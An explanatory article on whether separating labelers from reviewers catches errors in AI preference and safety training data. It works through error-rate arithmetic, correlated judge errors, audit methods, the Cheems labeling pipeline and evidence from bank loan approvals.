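# Separating labelers from reviewers: does it catch errors in AI feedback data?

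## What does it mean to separate labelers from reviewers, and what is it meant to catch?

Separating labelers from reviewers is a form of quality control for the human judgments that AI developers use as training data. One person, the labeler, makes the first judgment on an item, such as which of two answers is better or whether a request is dangerous. A different person, the reviewer, checks that judgment and may accept, change or reject it. Companies have long used a similar accounting rule, segregation of duties, which bars any one person from both carrying out and approving a transaction.

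Datasets contain mistakes for a reviewer to find. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) collected estimates of the share of wrong labels in some of the best-known datasets: 5.8% in ImageNet (photographs), 6.1% in the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (names in text), 23.9% in TACRED (relations between people, places and organizations) and up to 30% in GoEmotions (feelings in text). They also observe that only a few studies have measured how well common methods of quality control work.

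### From a judgment to a trained model

In an invented example, a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell. Answer A correctly gives 1989 in one sentence. Answer B gives 1991 in two well-written paragraphs about the Cold War. The project's guidelines put accuracy above style, but the labeler reads quickly and marks B as better.

That mark becomes one record of preference data. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes the standard form of a record, which contains a prompt, two answers, and a 1 or a 0 for which answer won. A developer uses many such records to train a reward model, a separate model that scores an answer to a prompt. Training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which works with Chinese-language data, uses a core penalty of −log σ(d) on each comparison, where d is the winner's score minus the loser's and σ is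 a curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model already scores answer A one point above answer B. If the label correctly marks A as the winner, d = 1 and the penalty is 0.31. If it wrongly marks B as the winner, d = −1 and the penalty is 1.31, and the label pushes the two scores in the wrong direction about 2.7 times as hard as the correct label would push them in the right one. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

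The quality of labels can matter more than their number. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on about 38,000 human comparisons and another on about 332,000 comparisons by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On their test of public prompts, the human-trained model was 85% accurate and the other was 78% accurate. That test favors the human-trained model because their own labelers supplied the answer key, but the human-trained model also scored higher on RewardBench, an English test from another group, by 90% to 82%.

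Safety labels are used more directly. A person judges whether a request or an answer breaks a written policy, and how badly. The developer then trains a classifier on those judgments to flag or block similar text. If enough labels are wrong, the classifier lets dangerous requests through or blocks harmless ones.

### Four arrangements, one comparison

People in the field use the word "review" for at least four arrangements, which do quite different things to the Berlin Wall item.

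In visible review, the reviewer sees the labeler's choice on opening the item. Much of the appeal of this method is that confirming a judgment is usually quicker than making a new one. A reviewer who checks the date changes the label from B to A, but one who skims and finds B persuasive leaves it. The reviewer can also change a right label to a wrong one (a false correction).

With blind second labels, another person sees the same prompt and the same two answers, but not the first label. If they pick A, the labels disagree and an adjudicator decides, but if they also mistakenly pick B, nobody checks the item again. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used this method to code how 41 research papers describe their own labeling. Two people coded each labeling task independently and discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained. Klie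 and colleagues found that most datasets with adjudication settle disagreements by majority vote, so the adjudicator need not be more expert than the labelers, or even a person. Some teams discard the disputed items. The *Omni-Reward* (2025) team dropped 15% of the samples for its reward model test set because labelers could not agree on the preferred answer.

A sampled audit leaves most items unreviewed. If an auditor draws 5 items in every 100, the Berlin Wall item has a one-in-twenty chance of being reviewed, and the audit mainly serves to estimate how many wrong labels remain in the rest. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a benchmark of images for testing AI models, used such an audit. An expert who did not know of any earlier flags reviewed 500 images that nobody had flagged, and the team extrapolated from the result that the whole set had fewer than 100 critical errors, or under 0.5%.

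Planted items test the labeler without checking the Berlin Wall label. The data's owner slips in another comparison with a known answer and scores the labeler on that. A labeler who fails enough of these may lose the job, and the owner may discard that labeler's other work, including the Berlin Wall label. Owners can test reviewers the same way, by putting a deliberately wrong label in the review queue.

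### The faults a check might face

How much a second person helps depends on why the label is wrong. Sometimes the labeler meant A and clicked B. These slips are more or less random, so a second person is unlikely to make the same one and has a fair chance of noticing it. Other times the labeler has misread the guidelines. A labeler who thinks that thorough answers should win will make the same mistake on every item of this kind, and a reviewer who sees several of them can explain the guideline to the labeler as well as fix the labels.

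A reviewer is less likely to catch a bias that the labeler shares. If both lean towards long answers, they agree with each other, and their agreement looks like quality. Wen and colleagues checked their own labelers for this bias. The labelers favored the longer of two answers when the gap in length was moderate and tended to prefer the shorter one when the gap was large, though neither tendency was very pronounced. More generally, Klie and colleagues explain that agreement measures reliability, meaning that repeated labeling gives the same result. A dataset must be reliable to be valid, but it can be reliable and still not measure what it was supposed to.

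Low effort comes more from the labeler than from the item, and Cai and Li model it with a formula. If *p* is the share of people who would prefer answer A, a labeler with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks A with probability 1/2 + η(*p* − 1/2). The labeler picks either answer with equal probability when η = 0, and picks A as often as the population would when η = 1.

Some labelers go further and deliberately fabricate their feedback. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset gathered through an outside vendor. The researchers asked labelers to justify 28% of their choices in writing, then audited the justifications. They removed labelers who kept giving poor feedback, who pasted the same feedback repeatedly, or whom they suspected of having an AI write it. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 people for failing multiple checks.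 The written justifications gave the auditors something to examine, since a click on A or B doesn't show how the labeler chose.

Honest disagreement belongs on the list, although it is not an error. Suppose 70% of people prefer A. Under Cai and Li's model, two fully attentive labelers working separately will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% for two people choosing at random. The agreement rate on contested items therefore barely distinguishes careful work from random guessing, and a reviewer who "corrects" the minority label only replaces one opinion with another.

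### Segregation of duties, and how far the analogy goes

*A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* (Ferroni, 2022) gives the definition of segregation of duties (SoD) from ISACA, a professional body for information-systems auditors: no employee or group of employees should be in a position both to commit and to conceal errors or fraud in the normal course of their duties. The four duties to be separated are authorization, custody, recordkeeping and verification, which accountants often call reconciliation.

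The idea is very old. Anderson (1976), in *Discussant's Response to An Auditing Perspective of the Historical Development*, mentions that duties were divided among the Pharaoh's scribes, and that in Rome the censors could order payments but the quaestors handled the money. The medieval English Exchequer kept three independent records, which officials compared at the end of the year. Most of these early controls protected rulers' funds rather than merchants'. The accounting profession's own definitions came much later. In 1936, the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" as measures to safeguard cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of bookkeeping (quoted in Hay, 1993, *Internal control*).

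The Roman and English devices resemble different practices in labeling. An official who pays only on another's order is like a labeler whose work needs a reviewer's approval. Three clerks who keep separate books are like blind second labelers. Blind second labeling repeats a duty instead of dividing it, so it is closer to the four-eyes principle, which requires only that at least two people take part before a decision takes effect.

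| Duty | In a purchasing office | In a labeling project | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | A manager approves the purchase | A reviewer approves the label | Close |
| Recordkeeping | A clerk enters the order | A labeler enters the judgment | Close |
| Custody | Someone holds the checks or receives the goods | An administrator controls the stored data | Loose: labelers hold little worth stealing |
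| Reconciliation | Someone compares the books with the bank statement | Someone compares the label with another label or a known answer | Very loose for preferences |

Ferroni stresses that duties conflict only when the same person performs them on the same asset. This carries over well to labeling, so a project does not need permanent reviewers. Labelers can review each other's items as long as they do not review their own.

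Reconciliation does not transfer well from accounting to labeling. An accountant who doubts a ledger can count the cash or ask the bank for a statement, and neither depends on anyone's opinion of the ledger. A reviewer can similarly check the Berlin Wall item by looking up the year. But if both answers were correct, and one was brief and the other warm, the reviewer could only compare the label with another opinion. Safety labels are in between, because there is a written policy but people have to interpret it. Planted items are not a fully outside standard either, because someone had to decide their known answers.

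Labeling projects that separate labelers from reviewers face two problems already known in accounting. Anderson pointed out that a control is clearly operating when a checker catches an error, but nobody can prove that it is operating between catches. The other problem is collusion. UCLA's *Segregation of Duties (Preventive & Detective)*, a short list of rules for university staff, recommends separating duties partly because it discourages collusion. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, names collusion as the reason separation cannot give absolute protection. These positions are compatible because separation forces anyone who wants to cheat to find a partner but does not stop two people who cheat together.

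### A real pipeline: Cheems

Cheems, a project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, produced a test set for Chinese reward models and a preference dataset to train them. Its labeling process combined all four arrangements. Each of the 29 professional labelers compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day. That is roughly 12 minutes a set, which gave them time to look up facts.

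Two labelers first judge each prompt without seeing each other's work, and they must reach 90% agreement. They discuss any disagreements and are supposed to settle them using written guidelines, not personal judgment. Serious disputes go to a data delivery team, then a data operations team, then the developers of the algorithm. The delivery team then verifies 30% of the labels, the operations team independently verifies another 30%, and researchers validate the final results. The teams also continually agree on reference answers and plant those items among the review tasks to test the reviewers too. Work approved at one stage can be rejected at any later stage. Wen and colleagues expect this to reward independent assessment over simple agreement.

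In Cai and Li's model, two attentive labelers working without guidelines reach 90% agreement only if about 95% of people would choose the same answer. Few open-ended prompts are likely to produce such a clear favorite, so the guidelines probably account for much of the agreement. Cheems labelers score every answer from 0 to 5 against written criteria, so they are partly applying a rule rather than only expressing a preference.

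The two 30% checks leave many labels that neither team reviews. That share is 40% if the teams check entirely different items, 49% if each draws at random from the whole set, and at least 70% if the operations team samples only from what the delivery team has already verified. The published description is compatible with any of these.

Unlike the two original labelers, the reviewers see the labels they are checking. Wen and colleagues call this "single-blind" review. They say it lets experienced reviewers, who are scarcer than ordinary labelers, cover more items. They did not test whether the same reviewers would have caught more errors without seeing the labels.

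Cheems does not report how many wrong labels each layer caught, how often a later stage overturned an approval, or how reviewers scored on the planted items. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers, and found that papers often leave out how disagreements were resolved and how much labelers agreed. The closest figure to an error rate in Cheems is a conflict ratio, which compares the original labels with the final rankings. It was 0.20 for prompts from public datasets and 0.22 for prompts from real users. Conflicts arise when the labels form a loop, with A above B, B above C and C above A. An algorithm then merges the looped answers into a tie, on the assumption that their quality is similar. Some loops will come from labelers' mistakes and others from answers that people cannot consistently rank, but the ratio does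 not distinguish between them.

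## How much can a second look catch, and how would you measure it?

Reviewers remove errors when they correct wrong labels, and add errors when they change right labels to wrong ones. Whether a project like Cheems gains from visible review therefore depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of labels that the labeler gets wrong, *d* the detection rate (the share of those wrong labels that the reviewer finds and corrects) and *f* the share of right labels that the reviewer spoils. The wrong labels that the reviewer misses make up *p*(1 − *d*) of the data, and the false corrections make up (1 − *p*)*f*. Together:

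error after review = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

In a hypothetical project with 10,000 labels, 1,000 are wrong (*p* = 10%). With a detection rate of 60%, the reviewer fixes 600 errors and misses 400. The reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the 9,000 correct labels, which adds 180 errors. After review, 580 labels are wrong, or 5.8%.

Now suppose the owner hires better labelers, who get only 300 labels wrong (*p* = 3%). Their mistakes are probably harder to spot, so let the detection rate fall to 40%. The reviewer fixes 120 errors, leaves 180, and wrongly changes 2% of the 9,700 correct labels, which is 194. That makes 374 wrong labels, or 3.7%, so the owner has paid for 10,000 checks that made the data worse.

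### When review breaks even

Review improves the data only if corrections outnumber false corrections, that is, if *pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*. Equivalently, the detection rate must exceed *f* times the ratio of right labels to wrong ones. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same condition for AI models that revise earlier answers. The ratio is 3 when 75% of the first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 97% it is about 32, so a reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of right labels would need to catch about 65% of wrong ones to break even.

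The same reviewer can therefore help one project and harm another. A review step that helped when the labelers were new can also become harmful as they improve, even if the reviewers don't change how they work.

Reitich measured a large loss of this kind. Llama 3.2, a small language model, solved 500 arithmetic problems and got 419 right. It then solved them again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral, in its prompt. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of the right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles swapped, Mistral fixed 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. These were models re-solving problems, not people checking labels, so the rates don't carry over to label review, but fixed and spoiled answers can be counted there in the same way.

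One low-effort repair is to check the reviewer's changes. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) considers a team that adopts only some of a reviewer's corrections, so the result depends on how often it adopts the good ones and the bad ones. In the 3% project, the reviewer proposes 314 changes, of which 120 are right. Suppose a third person looks at only those 314 and correctly judges 95% of the good changes and 95% of the bad ones. About 114 good changes and 10 bad ones go through, and the error rate falls from 3% to about 2%. This requires one extra judgment on about 3% of the items.

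The formula needs a refinement for labels with more than two options, such as a five-point severity scale, because a reviewer can spot an error and still choose the wrong correction. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the detection rate into the chance of flagging a wrong answer and the chance that the repair is right. A reviewer who flags 80% of wrong labels and correctly repairs three-quarters of those has a detection rate of 60%. Some of the other flagged labels may change from one wrong value to another, which *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) counts separately as a "miscorrection".

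### Reviewing only some of the items

Many owners can't afford to review everything. If the reviewer sees a random share *s* of the items, the benefit shrinks in proportion:

error after review = *p* − *s*[*pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*]

In the project with a 10% error rate, full review removes 4.2 percentage points of error. Reviewing 30% of the items removes 1.26 points and leaves an error rate of 8.7%. This does little for an owner who wants clean data, although a random sample is still useful for estimating the error rate.

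Reviewing items that are likely to be wrong works better than reviewing items at random. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives an idea of how much better, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which two later teams relabeled. By one of those relabelings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. A standard image classifier disagrees with the label on about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of the labels in that quarter are wrong. A reviewer who checked only that quarter would see about 63% of all the wrong labels, compared with 25% in a random quarter. Among the 1,892 photographs on which all 66 of Guo's main classifiers disagree with the label, 61% of the labels are wrong. The break-even condition hardly matters for those photographs, because a reviewer could spoil right labels at a higher rate than they fixed wrong ones and still improve the data.

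The gain is probably smaller in preference data, where a reward model may disagree with a label only because the labeler has unusual tastes.

### Two blind labels and an adjudicator

Blind second labels follow the same arithmetic, with different values of *d* and *f*. Suppose two labelers each get 10% of binary labels wrong, and an adjudicator who settles their disagreements errs 5% of the time. If the labelers' mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items, and the adjudicator never sees those because the labels agree. The labelers disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of items, and the adjudicator gets 5% of those wrong, which adds errors on 0.9% of all items. The final error rate is 1.9%.

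Labelers who share a bias or a misreading of the guidelines tend to be wrong on the same items. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 for independent mistakes, 1 for identical ones), both are wrong with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). At *ρ* = 0.3, this is 1% + 0.3 × 9% = 3.7%. They disagree on only 12.6% of items, and the adjudicator gets 0.6% of all items wrong, which brings the total error rate to 4.3%. The error rate has more than doubled, but the labelers' agreement has risen from 82% to 87%, so an owner who judges the data by agreement would think it had improved.

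| Arrangement, starting from 10% wrong | Judgments per item | Wrong labels left | Extra judgments per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, no check | 1 | 10% | |
| Visible review of a random 30% | 1.3 | 8.7% | 24 |
| Visible review of everything | 2 | 5.8% | 24 |
| Two blind labels and an adjudicator, *ρ* = 0.3 | 2.13 | 4.3% | 20 |
| Two blind labels and an adjudicator, *ρ* = 0 | 2.18 | 1.9% | 15 |

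The table counts a visible check as a full judgment, which overstates the work involved. If confirming a label takes half as long as making one, visible review takes the equivalent of 12 judgments per error removed, less than any other method, though it still leaves more errors behind.

If the two labelers' mistakes are independent, two blind labels and an adjudicator catch 85.5% of wrong first labels and spoil only 0.5% of right ones, assuming the second labeler is right 90% of the time and the adjudicator 95%. A correlation of 0.3 between the labelers' mistakes cuts the detection rate to 60%, the same as the visible reviewer's. Blind labeling then leaves fewer errors than visible review only because it makes fewer false corrections. These drop to 0.35% of right labels, since two people have to err before a right label changes. This matters most when the first labels are good. In the 3%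 project, where visible review did harm, two blind labels and an adjudicator would leave about 1.2% of labels wrong even with the correlation at 0.3.

An adjudicator error rate of 5% may be too optimistic, since the adjudicator sees only disputed items, which are likely to be the hard ones. If the adjudicator is a third labeler who also errs 10% of the time, the process amounts to a majority vote, and 2.8% of labels would still be wrong, assuming the labelers' mistakes are independent.

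The nearest experiment comes from data entry. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) put deliberate errors into 20 data sheets and randomly assigned 412 undergraduates to different ways of finding them. Entering the data a second time and comparing the two versions was substantially more accurate than checking by eye or reading aloud. The remaining errors commonly arose when students made the two versions match each other instead of the original sheet, which sometimes introduced new errors. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person, which supports using an adjudicator who made neither label.

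### How correlated are real mistakes?

How much a second look can catch determines whether the 1.9% or the 4.3% is closer to the truth, and most direct measurements are of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to classify the relation between pairs of sentences, with the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, *k* judges with an average correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

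On a preference task the correlation was 0.44. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder figure, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. It also finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not get rid of the shared errors.

People seem to share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which by the same formula means a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. In the example above, a correlation of 0.12 would leave 2.9% of labels wrong, and 0.44 would leave 5.5%. But the human correlation is likely to be higher than this estimate, because Kohli took the human majority as the right answer, so any mistake that most people made was counted as correct.

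Clinical research offers a rougher check with an outside standard. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled published error rates and found a rate of 0.29% when one person typed in the data. The rate was 0.14% when two people typed it in independently and a third resolved the differences. If the typists' errors were independent and the adjudicator erred 5% of the time, the rate with two typists should have been about 0.03%. It may have been higher because both typists made some of the same errors, such as misreading the same handwriting. The gap could also partly reflect differences between the studies, which counted errors in different ways.

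Repeated reviews also help less when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose a label has a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1. The reviewer from the first example passes 98% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 2.45, to about 22 to 1. A pass from a second, independent reviewer would raise them to 54 to 1. But if both reviewers like long answers, and the wrong labels that the first reviewer passed all favor a long answer, the second will pass them too and the odds will stay at 22 to 1. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, use a preference item of this kind to motivate a method that tracks two explanations together, that the label is right or that the judges share a bias. The method can then select another inspection, a fresh label or a final ruling by an arbitrator, depending on which is worth its cost. Their model allows a bias to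 affect these three to different degrees, and a fresh label helps only if its result would differ between the two explanations. When shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, the method lowered the expected cost of checking and errors by a modest 4.65% on average, compared with tracking the label and the bias separately.

### Should one approval be enough, or two?

The calculations so far count every wrong label as equally bad. An owner choosing which answers are safe enough to train on may care much more about accepting an unsafe one than about rejecting a safe one. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, for organizations that accept or reject projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two screeners in a row approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one screener rejects goes to another,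 and a single approval is enough.

Let *g* be the chance that a screener approves a good project and *b* the chance that they approve a bad one. A hierarchy accepts *g*² of the good projects and *b*² of the bad ones, while a polyarchy accepts 1 − (1 − *g*)² and 1 − (1 − *b*)². With *g* = 90% and *b* = 20%, for example:

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 90% | 20% |
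| Hierarchy: both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Polyarchy: one is enough | 99% | 36% |

If the screeners are equally fallible in both, a hierarchy always rejects more good projects than a polyarchy and accepts fewer bad ones. The two structures treat a project differently only when it gets what Sah and Stiglitz call a mixed review, so the choice between them depends on whether the projects with mixed reviews are, taken together, worth accepting.

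Suppose the same screeners check 1,000 candidate answers for safety, and 900 are safe. They give mixed reviews to 162 safe answers and 32 unsafe ones. Accepting all 194 makes sense if an unsafe answer does less than about five times as much harm as a safe answer does good. Above that, the owner should require two approvals. Instead of accepting or rejecting them all, the owner can pay an adjudicator for another opinion on each, which is worth more when there are many of both kinds.

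This comparison holds *g* and *b* fixed, but in Sah and Stiglitz's extension, screeners in a hierarchy set a looser standard because they know someone else will check. A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), adds committees to the comparison and works out how many evaluations are worth their cost.

### The share of labels that reviewers change

An owner who doesn't know *d* and *f* can't use these calculations. The number a project is most likely to have already is the share of labels that reviewers changed, but this doesn't measure the share of errors they caught. In the 10% project, the reviewer changed 780 labels (7.8%), and 600 of those changes were corrections. A reviewer who changed the same number at random would correct about 78 labels and spoil 702, raising the error rate to 16.2%. A low share is just as ambiguous, because it could come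 from good labelers or from a reviewer who approves everything.

Comparing total accuracy before and after review is better, but it gives only the difference between the number of corrections and the number of false corrections. Reitich illustrates this with an earlier test by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 math problems right at first and 183 right after trying to correct itself. The model may have changed 8 right answers to wrong ones and fixed none of its 9 errors, or changed 17 right answers to wrong ones and fixed all 9 errors.

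A detection rate can also mislead on its own. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* points out that a reviewer can get a high detection rate just by rejecting indiscriminately.

### Planted errors

An owner can measure *d* by putting known errors into the review queue. If reviewers catch 130 of 200 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 65%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 58% and 72%.

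Planted errors measure only *d*, so the queue also needs items with labels known to be right to measure *f*. If reviewers change 4 of 200 such items, the estimate is 2%, but the plausible range runs from about 1% to 5%. Estimating a 2% rate to within one point takes about 750 items. Uncertainty in *f* matters more than uncertainty in *d* because, in the 10% project, each additional point of *f* adds 0.9 points to the final error rate, while each additional point of *d* removes only 0.1.

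The bigger difficulty is making the planted errors realistic. Flipping labels at random creates many obvious mistakes, such as an incoherent answer marked as better than a good one, and reviewers will catch a larger share of these than of the errors labelers really make. Errors from past audits are more realistic, but they include only errors that somebody found. Planting errors may also change how hard reviewers work, in which case the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

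### Blind relabeling

Alternatively, you can draw a random sample of approved items, have someone relabel them without seeing the approved labels, and resolve any disagreements. If 20 of 400 sampled labels are wrong, then about 5% of all approved labels are wrong, give or take 2 percentage points. Because the items are real, their difficulty is realistic.

This gives the error left after review. To recover *d* and *f*, the owner must also have kept each item's pre-review label. Each sampled item then falls into one of four groups: wrong and fixed, wrong and missed, right and kept, or right and spoiled. Purely random sampling is an inefficient way to find items in the first two groups. In the 10% project, a random sample of 400 items would include only about 40 that started out wrong, and the estimate of *d* would be uncertain by 15 points either way. Sampling the changed labels separately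 helps, since they are few and include every correction and every false correction.

People who relabel data make mistakes too. Two relabelings of ImageNet found that 11.1% and 15.7% of the labels were wrong, and they agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the photographs. Both involved identifying objects in pictures, so agreement on subtler judgments could easily be lower.

Missed errors can make an estimate much too low. In part of ImageNet-Hard, another image benchmark, one annotator's blind labels put the share of wrong labels at 41%, and Guo raised the estimate to 57% to allow for errors the annotator had missed. An owner can make a similar correction by including some items with known answers in the relabeler's work. The owner can use these to measure the detection rate (the share of wrong labels the relabeler catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right labels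 the relabeler calls wrong). The corrected estimate is (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate). For example, if a relabeler who detects 80% of wrong labels and raises no false alarms finds 4% of the approved labels wrong, the true share is about 5%.

Two relabelers can catch some of each other's misses by talking. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labeled each example independently, without seeing the original label, and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed in discussion, 69.3% changed towards finding a contradiction in the text that one of them had overlooked. They didn't discuss examples where both had overlooked a contradiction, because their labels agreed.

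### Capture-recapture

You can also estimate how many errors remain without knowing any answers in advance. For example, two reviewers might check the same items separately, with one finding 40 errors and the other 30, including 20 in common. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 40, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the second reviewer's 30 errors are half of all the errors, there are 60 in total. Together the reviewers found 50, so both missed about 10.

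In general, if one reviewer finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* of those are found by both, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces this use of the formula to the mathematician George Pólya in 1975, and Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the estimated number both missed as (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. A common variant for small numbers, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1, gives 59.5 here instead of 60.

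Software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions without knowing the true number of defects in any of them, so those sessions couldn't show whether the estimates were accurate.

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. When some are harder than others, both reviewers find the easy ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* notes this problem for misprints in books. Suppose the data in the example contains 100 errors, and 40 of them are confident factual mistakes that neither reviewer knows enough to notice. The reviewers would find 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common. The formula would still give 60 errors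 with 10 missed, but the reviewers would have missed 50.

False corrections, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If 5 of each reviewer's finds were correct labels flagged by mistake, and no such label was flagged by both, the true counts are 35 errors for the first reviewer, 25 for the second and 20 found by both. The estimated total then drops from 60 to 44. An adjudicator should therefore confirm each find before anyone calculates the estimate.

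According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors, more than most labeling projects would assign to one item. Projects could assign that many to a small sample. Extra reviewers make the estimate more stable and can show that some errors are harder to find than others, but reviewers from the same pool with the same training may all miss the same 40 errors.

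## Does splitting duties reduce errors and fraud in companies?

Requiring a second person's approval sharply reduced bad loans at one European bank. At six Swiss banks, the same requirement led loan officers to submit more flattering ratings, and the reviewers' corrections did not make the ratings more accurate. Lending is useful for studying review because a bank eventually learns which borrowers stopped paying, whereas a labeling project can only estimate the errors it missed.

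### A second approver for risky mortgages

In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications to a major European bank. Defaults fell by more than half when a risk manager had to approve the loan.

The working-paper version, Berg (2014), describes the bank's procedure in detail. A loan officer collected information such as the applicant's income, debts and the value of the home. The bank's software then produced a rating, from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), and a loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the property). If both were good enough, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. Otherwise a risk manager, who never spoke to the applicant, read the file and made the final decision.

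In May 2009 the bank began requiring a risk manager's approval for more loans. Until then, only loans larger than the property's value needed it. Afterwards, so did loans of 90% to 100% of the value if the borrower was rated 6, 7 or 8, and loans of 72% to 90% if the borrower was rated 8. The table shows the share of loans of 90% to 100% of the property's value that defaulted within two years.

| Borrower's rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 |
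|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% (no second approval) | 4.36% (no second approval) |
| 6 | 14.15% (no second approval) | 2.54% (risk manager must approve) |

The table allows a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in a group that a new rule affects with the change in a group that it does not. Defaults among borrowers rated 5, whom the rule did not affect, fell to 47% of their earlier rate, probably because the economy was recovering. If defaults among borrowers rated 6 had fallen in the same proportion, 6.6% of them would have defaulted. Only 2.5% did, which is about 60% fewer. Berg gets almost the same figure across all 31,603 of the bank's loans, and it hardly changes after allowing for loan size, the borrower's age and other characteristics.

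Berg found no sign that default rates in the two groups were already moving in different directions, which would have made the comparison misleading. The rates were roughly flat in both groups before May 2009, and the extra fall in the affected group came suddenly, when the rule changed.

Reading the table from top to bottom also gives a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, assuming they are otherwise much alike. Before the change, borrowers rated 6 defaulted more often than borrowers rated 5, as expected. Once risk managers had to approve their loans, borrowers rated 6 defaulted less often. After allowing for the fact that defaults generally rise as ratings worsen, Berg estimates that the risk managers cut the odds of default by 66%. Ratings are whole numbers, so the main estimate uses only two grades on each side of the cutoff, but wider and narrower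 ranges gave similar results.

Loan officers could have spoiled this comparison by adjusting the figures they entered until an application no longer needed approval. The bank had kept both the first and final figures, so Berg could sort the loans by the first ones. The estimated reduction in defaults fell only slightly, from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9.

### Why the risk managers helped

Berg attributes the result to opposing incentives. Loan officers earned more if they lent more. The bank paid risk managers a fixed salary and blamed them, rather than the loan officers, if too many loans went bad. The paper's title refers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against making someone a saint. The economists Dewatripont and Tirole argued in 1999 that an organization can make better decisions if it gives two people opposite causes to defend, as a court does with prosecutors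 and defense lawyers.

A risk manager who only had to avoid blame could reject every application. An implicit commitment to accept a certain share prevented this, and the risk managers accepted about 80%.

Berg also tested two other explanations. If risk managers helped because they were more experienced, they should have made the most difference to inexperienced loan officers, but the effect was similar for experienced and inexperienced officers. If they helped by resisting favors to established customers, the effect should have been larger for those customers, but it was not.

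It is still possible that any careful second reader would have helped. One applicant's file counted the rent from an apartment twice, and the risk manager rejected the loan after correcting the income. Someone paid on volume might also have noticed the error, but would have had less reason to look for it. The bank paid all its loan officers one way and all its risk managers another, so nobody can use its records to separate the effect of the pay from the effect of a second look.

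The economist Bob DeYoung raised other doubts in his slides as a conference discussant (DeYoung, *Session on "Risk Management"*). He asked why the bank didn't simply change how it paid loan officers. A possible answer is that specialization works better, with one group rewarded for selling and another for weeding out mistakes. DeYoung also pointed out that the bank introduced the rule in a downturn, when defaults were very high, and that it might not be worth its cost in good times. The data also don't show how the rule affected the bank's earnings or growth.

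### Would the same reviewer improve a set of labels?

A reviewer can halve the default rate even if most of the applicants they reject would have paid. Suppose 1,000 applications reach the risk managers, and 50 of the borrowers would default. The risk managers accept 800, of whom 20 default, which is 2.5%, half the original rate. The 200 rejected applicants therefore include 30 who would have defaulted and 170 who would have paid. The detection rate is 60%, but the risk managers have also turned away 18% of the good borrowers.

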